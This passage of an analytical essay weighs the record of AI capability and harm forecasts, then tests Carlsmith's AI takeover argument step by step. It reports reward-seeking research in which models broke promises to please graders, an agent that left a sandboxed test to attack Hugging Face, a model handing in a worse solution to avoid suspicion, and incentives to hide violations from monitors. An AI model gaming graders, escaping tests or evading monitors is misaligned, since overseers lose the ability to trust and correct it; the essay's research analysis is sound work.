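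Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the trend anyway and finds that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this a naive extrapolation. It depends on the feedback loop continuing to speed up, an assumption that failed in forecasts of world population.

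### Five warnings of harm

Nobody keeps a record of warnings about AI harm comparable to these records of capability forecasts. Five prominent warnings concern fraud, fake text, elections, jobs and biological weapons.

The fraud warning did best, since it was both correct and on time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by 26 researchers in February 2018, looked about five years ahead and expected criminals to exploit "the use of speech synthesis for impersonation". In 2019, criminals imitated a German executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000, according to the company's insurer. In early 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which every colleague was fake. But the paper also warned of attackers crashing self-driving cars and releasing swarms of small drones,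 and a list that long will usually include at least one correct warning.

OpenAI's warning about fake text came too early. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles and automated spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. This warning is easier to judge than one that people obeyed, because anyone could use the model after its release and little harm followed. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had stopped five covert propaganda campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its much stronger later models. It said none had gained much of an audience through its tools. The company had foreseen the type of misuse about five years ahead but overestimated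 its effect.

Warnings that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections were mostly wrong. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said in June 2023 that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess" because social media would not protect people from AI fakes. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, which AI would make easier to produce, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. But researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made the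 deceptive ones cheaply without AI. AI fakes may have changed some votes, but nobody has found an election that they decided.

Schmidt is also one of the few people Todd credits with foreseeing AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, a forecast that a prominent skeptic called "pure fantasy". So he was right about AI's abilities, which were difficult to forecast, but wrong about its effect on voters.

AI did later gain the persuasive ability that the election warning assumed. In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and had been nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Covert influence works much less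 well. In an experiment with 3,160 people that November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. Opinion moved by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, quotes a co-author of *AI 2027* as conceding that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared".

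Forecasts about jobs have a longer history. In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI Forecast Ledger scores this as a miss. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Software had become good at spotting many abnormalities, but radiologists also talk to doctors, plan treatment and decide which scans to order, and cheaper reading may have increased the demand for scans.

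A broader warning about jobs is not yet due. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Todd finds no large effect on employment as of October 2026. Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other groups. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic may explain part of that fall. *AI 2027* forecast that in late 2026 AI would take some jobs, create others and put the market for junior programmers in turmoil. This milder forecast fits the evidence so far better than Amodei's does.

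The biology warning is the most serious and the hardest to score. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years, AI systems might "fill in all the missing pieces" that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. That period ended in July 2026 with no known attack of this kind. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The result counts against the warning, but a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models dated from the start of the period Amodei named.

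The AI Futures Project nevertheless scored its own similar prediction, that AI could offer substantial help to terrorists by late 2025, as on track. It cited the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to move their models to stricter safety categories for biological risk. But Anthropic said at the time that it was acting as a precaution and had not established that its model had crossed the threshold for the stricter category. A company's caution is weak evidence that the danger is real. If the stricter safeguards worked, they may also be one reason that no attack followed.

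### Abilities ahead of forecasts, harms behind them

The pattern partly resembles Ehrlich's. The most informed forecasters of AI's abilities have usually underestimated them, and public warnings of harm have usually been too early or too large. Forecasts of population size have a more mixed record, since Ehrlich's was almost exactly right and Charles's was far too low.

In both records, the harm forecasts were wrong about how people would respond. Voters did not believe whatever they saw, hospitals found other work for radiologists, and propagandists with better tools still had to find an audience. On the Remote Labor Index, AI matched professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects by late 2026. Someone who learned in 2023 that this would happen would probably have expected more upheaval in the labor market than there has been. If an ability arrives early and the predicted harm does not,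 the link between them is weaker than forecast.

The famines Ehrlich predicted became less likely as harvests rose and birth rates fell, so when his dates passed without them, later famines on that scale also became less plausible. AI, by contrast, is still becoming more capable, and faster than most forecasters expected. The failure of the 2024 election warnings is therefore less reassuring, because systems that out-persuade experts came two years later. People who warned about GPT-2 in 2019 were wrong about GPT-2, but their error was weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Each new generation of systems has to be checked again for harms the last one did not cause, and each check covers a shorter time.

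METR found the same gap between ability and harm when it reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The record of warnings about AI harm is too small to give a base rate. Of the warnings here whose dates have passed, the one about fraud came true and those about elections and radiologists did not. The warning about GPT-2 could count as wrong or as merely early. If it counts as wrong, the rule of succession gives the next warning a 33 percent chance of coming true, and if it counts as early but right, 50 percent. One disputed verdict moves the estimate by 17 percentage points. The five warnings were also hand-picked and may not represent the rest.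 Only the biology warning concerns deaths on a large scale, and the best evidence about it is one trial of systems that are more than a year old.

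## Testing an AI catastrophe argument step by step

Too few warnings about AI harm have reached their predicted dates to give a base rate, so judging the claim that AI may take control requires examining the argument for it. Ehrlich's doubling times were sound, but his famine forecast depended on his judgment about wheat, which was wrong. A reader who checked the two separately in 1968 could have seen that dependence. The steps of an argument about AI takeover can also be checked separately.

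### The argument in four steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the most widely discussed versions of the argument in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, engineering and strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and accurately represent how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises fit into four steps.

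1. **People build systems far more capable than themselves.** Carlsmith put the chance that this would be possible and affordable at 65 percent, and the chance that people would then have strong incentives to do it at 80 percent.
2. **The systems pursue aims their makers did not intend.** He saw a 40 percent chance that building systems without such aims would be much harder than building flawed ones that still looked attractive to use.
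3. **Oversight fails to catch this.** He gave 65 percent to systems in use seeking power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage.
4. **The systems gain lasting control.** He put the chance that humanity would lose its power for good at 40 percent, and the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe at 95 percent.

The product is about 5 percent. A year later Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

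AI has improved quickly since then, and 52 percent for the whole capability step now looks low. Raising it to 95 percent and changing nothing else would give a total of 9 percent. As with Ehrlich, being right about the trend supports the forecast less than it seems to, because most of the doubt is about the other steps.

### Whether far more capable systems will arrive

The argument for AI catastrophe requires AI to surpass people only once, in the abilities that bring power. The doomsday equation of 1960 required more, because population growth had to keep accelerating for 66 years.

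Recht points out that exponential progress in engineering requires exponentially growing resources, so the trend could end if investors lose patience. A software feedback loop would make progress less dependent on their money.

It also takes progress on work that no program can score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use checkable tasks. In Kapoor and colleagues' first trials, frontier agents wrote complete research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Running a company or outwitting a government is also open-ended work, so this is evidence against an early takeover. But it shows only that open-ended performance lags, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index, whose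 freelance projects are messier than exam questions, makes a permanent ceiling on it hard to believe.

Pessimists Archive objects that Yudkowsky assumes extra intelligence never brings diminishing returns. A reader who replied under the essay accepted that limits must exist somewhere but saw no sign of steeply diminishing returns near the human level. Data centers don't have to fit through the birth canal or run on about 20 watts, as human brains do. That is a good reason not to expect progress to stop exactly at the human level, but it doesn't show how far past that level AI can go before further gains become much harder.

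The people driving the trend could also slow it. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk now back calls to do so, perhaps for self-serving reasons. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) describes a proposal for a coordinated slowdown and notes that it would need a kind of agreement between competitors that would normally be improper.

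### Models that work for the grader

Companies train AI models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Sometimes the model earns a high score by doing something its developers didn't intend, which is called *reward hacking*. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

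*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what would score well and does it. The boat had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model might decline to cheat on a programming test because it reasons that the grader would notice. It then behaves as its makers intended, but its reason for doing so no longer holds when nobody is grading.

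Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by making users and the grader disagree. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on similar documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference between them showed whose preference the model followed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

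In a failed first attempt, the documents described only one party's preference. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, treated a European legal requirement for a certain style as evidence that the leadership wanted it too. The later design described two opposed preferences, so a model could not treat one as a clue to the other. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but on three of the four tests it placed the user-pleasing model slightly on the grader's side. They attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

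Højmark and colleagues then examined four snapshots that OpenAI had saved while training its model o3, in a run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did when the documents set it against the users, the leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and they do not know why.

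Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. This time, one copy's documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
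|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same widening gap. In the right-hand column, where the documents said that honesty scored well, the late snapshot kept its promise more often than the early one. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to the grader, which helps or hurts people depending on whether they grade the right things.

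The evidence has limits. The snapshots had not gone through the safety training that companies give models before release, and the tests mostly involved code. The effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that had learned to cheat on tests. On one coding choice, learning to cheat raised the shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3, so both results may be right.

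### Why the trait could spread

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research propose a way to measure why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents such measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing the verbal arguments that now dominate the subject. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can prevail if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

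An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of whatever habit earned a high score. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts with odds of 1 in 100, and the general habit of working out what the grader rewards starts at 1 in a million. If 100 rounds all use the same kind of task, the odds of both double 100 times, and the trick's odds stay 10,000 times as high. If the rounds cover 100 different kinds of task, each trick's odds double only once, to 1 in 50. The general habit's odds double every round and pass those of the tricks within 15 rounds.

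By the same calculation, training favors any habit that earns reward on every task, including doing what the user plainly asked for. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend, so they can reduce the pressure toward it by grading better. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could select, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Developers can also use *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that a reward for taking it does not teach a general habit of cheating.

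### Whether oversight would catch it

In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI's models left a supposedly isolated test of hacking skills, exploited an unknown software flaw and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that OpenAI had loosened its usual restrictions for the test and that the models had not developed a political agenda. Meinke thinks the models were seeking reward. He reasons that training had surely never rewarded an attack on Hugging Face, so they must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score.

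Sam describes a more skeptical reading of this and similar incidents, that the laboratories were simply careless about network security. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the idea of a rebellion but still sees risks. These readings are compatible. Better isolation would probably have stopped the agent, but an agent that attacks an outside company to do well on a test is still pursuing an aim its makers did not intend.

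*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives behind such behavior. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It finishes 40 percent of the time if it obeys the rule and 90 percent if it does not. Breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than half of the violations. A monitor that catches 60 percent therefore makes obedience the better policy. But if further training also teaches the agent to hide violations and the rate drops to 30 percent, breaking the rule earns 0.6 points on average against 0.4 for obeying, so the extra training has made the system less safe. Doubling the penalty would make obedience the better policy again, but only until the rate fell below 25 percent. Baum doubts that separate training in good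 behavior solves this, because an agent that can recognize such training can learn to follow the rules only there.

The same difficulty applies to safety tests. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 30 percent. A safe model is then about three times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Højmark and colleagues quote an Anthropic report in which a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

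Auditors are improving as well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors they had planted. Under their first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included models with no planted behaviors. The small auditor they trained this way matched a much larger one and rarely raised false alarms. Still, they cite a recent benchmark in which the auditing systems companies use mostly failed against models hardened to resist them. It is also unclear how well an auditor that finds planted behaviors would find ones nobody anticipated.

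In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith describes what developers would have to do to succeed. They would have to make a system follow instructions in situations where it cannot do serious harm, make sure that it is not faking, learn how its behavior carries over to situations where it could do serious harm, and give it instructions that rule out going rogue. Højmark and colleagues' results mainly concern whether a system is faking and how its behavior carries over. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", so the organization now puts more effort into studying how training shapes behavior.

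### How AI differs from a food shortage

The response that made Ehrlich's forecast fail came from farmers, breeders and traders, and no opponent was trying to stop them. The AI case differs in several ways, some of which make a response easier.

| | Population and food | Advanced AI | A response to AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives the trend | Hundreds of millions of couples | A handful of companies | Easier |
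| Who can help | Breeders, farmers, traders | All kinds of people, and AI systems that audit others | Easier |
| Who profits from responding | The farmer who plants better seed | Often the rivals of a company that slows down | Harder |
| How trouble shows | Prices rise and people go hungry | Possibly not at all, if systems recognize tests | Harder |
| How the danger adapts | Pests evolve over years | Systems may learn to evade monitors during training | Harder |
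| What follows a failure | Another harvest | After a takeover, no second attempt | Harder |

Kapoor and colleagues offer the best argument that people would have time. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by what AI can do. AI may find drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had described AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Applied to takeover, the argument would be that a system needs money, factories, electricity and weapons, and that people run all of these and can refuse, delay or shut them down. Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover, which they call the most neglected defense.

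They describe the opposing view as holding that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome such bottlenecks. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, to some of the industry's strongest critics.

Institutional bottlenecks slow actors that need permission. A drug company has to wait for its trials, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face acted without permission. Institutions would therefore slow an AI system that had to build factories much more than one that stole money or sabotaged networks. They also slow the people trying to respond. Even in the successful case of the Montreal Protocol, governments reached agreement thirteen years after chemists first warned about CFCs. If institutions slow both sides, the important question is which side can do more without them.

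Warnings would probably come before a takeover, and some arguably already have. The Hugging Face attack was public within weeks, and the company reconstructed what the agent had done. It would be worrying if warnings stopped because systems had learned to avoid detection, since an observer could not easily tell that from a real improvement. Someone who expects this should say in advance what a real improvement would look like, because otherwise no evidence could reassure them.

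### From broken promises to lasting control

Researchers have observed models that break promises to finish a task, search for the program that grades them, and attack outside systems during a test. The rest of the takeover argument is inference. A takeover would require systems whose aims last beyond a single task, many copies that act together or at least do not report one another, and a way to keep power while governments and armies try to take it back. The gap between the observed behavior and a takeover resembles the one between theft and war in the bare-branches forecast.

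It is also unclear why a model that seeks high scores would want to take power. Højmark and colleagues consider two possibilities. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, in which case the most extreme outcome is that it seizes control of the grading. Or it might seek approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining, and it would then have no reason to behave once the graders lost their power over it. The second possibility fits a takeover much better, but their method does not distinguish the two.

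Evidence for one step can weaken another, as with the Shenzhen prisoners, who stole in order to afford a wedding. A model that becomes honest as soon as it learns that honesty scores well is still responding to the people who set the scores. That makes it less like a model that patiently hides its own plans and cares about the scores only as cover, though a model that hid its plans well enough would get the same scores.

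The final step depends heavily on how much of an advantage intelligence gives. The reader who defended Yudkowsky against Pessimists Archive thought that a billion copies of an AI as smart as Einstein, cooperating flawlessly, could probably already destroy the world. Much of that argument depends on the flawless cooperation, and nobody has shown that copies would share a goal that outlasts their separate tasks. No experiment has tested lasting control, and a realistic one would be hard to run safely.

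A disaster could also happen without a takeover. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) repeats his 2024 view that failed alignment is much more likely than malign intent to cause a catastrophe. A system with a badly chosen objective could shut down power grids and kill many people without keeping control of anything.

### What multiplying the steps does

If an argument has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. Someone who accepts those odds should find the conclusion unlikely even though every step is likely. People often miss this because a vivid story makes its steps feel like one event. Modest changes in the odds of each step also change the result a lot, to 59 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance and 17 percent if each has a 70 percent chance.

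Multiplying the chances of each step can also give a figure that is much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, or 2 percent overall, and Trump won. Yudkowsky named this error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Each estimate should be conditional on Trump having survived the earlier stages, and a candidate who has survived four is stronger than he first seemed. Splitting an event into more steps makes the problem worse, since even twenty steps at 90 percent each give only 12 percent.

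Links between steps can raise or lower the result. Five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance, have a 33 percent chance of all happening. Suppose it is equally likely that controlling advanced AI is very hard, so that all five steps are certain, or only moderately hard, so that each has a 60 percent chance. Each step still has an average chance of 80 percent, but the chance of all five rises to 54 percent because the difficulty of control affects every step. Suppose instead that obvious misbehavior frightens companies into better oversight, which lowers the chance of oversight failing to 50 percent. If the other four steps stay at 80 percent, the chance of all five falls to 20 percent.

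There may also be several routes to a takeover. Systems could break out suddenly, or companies and governments could hand over decisions one at a time until they could not take them back. If two independent routes each had a 33 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 55 percent. If both required the same far more capable systems, it would be 52 percent. People who expect no takeover also rely on a chain, because the world has to avoid a takeover every year. With a 2 percent risk each year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is 67 percent. That leaves a 33 percent risk, the same as five steps at 80 percent each.

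Splitting the argument into steps does little to settle how likely catastrophe is. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, asked other researchers to review his report and estimate the probability of each premise. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent. A sensible approach is to also estimate the overall probability directly, compare it with the product of the premise probabilities, and look for the step that explains the difference.

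### Findings that would change the estimate

Each step needs its own evidence, and some of it is within reach.

| Step | Would strengthen it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Far more capable systems | Expert reviewers accept AI agents' research papers as often as human ones | AI keeps failing at open-ended work while spending goes on rising |
| Unintended aims | Models still follow the grader after full safety training | The Olmo result recurs in larger models with more reinforcement learning |
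| Failed oversight | Investigators find harmful behavior that a released model had hidden for months | Auditors reliably find behaviors that rival teams have tried to hide |
| Lasting control | An agent spreads to outside computers and survives weeks of efforts to remove it | Defenders with ordinary tools regularly contain stronger agents in realistic exercises |

Evidence about aims is the easiest to collect. One person attempted the Olmo replication during a training course and published the code, and companies could run the same test on their models before and after safety training. Under Carlsmith's numbers, a result that raised the probability of unintended aims from 40 to 80 percent would raise his total from 5 to 10 percent. Strong evidence that people could always win back control would change the total by a larger factor. If it cut the probability of the final step from 38 to 5 percent,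 the total would drop from 5 to 0.7 percent. Almost all experiments so far concern aims and oversight.
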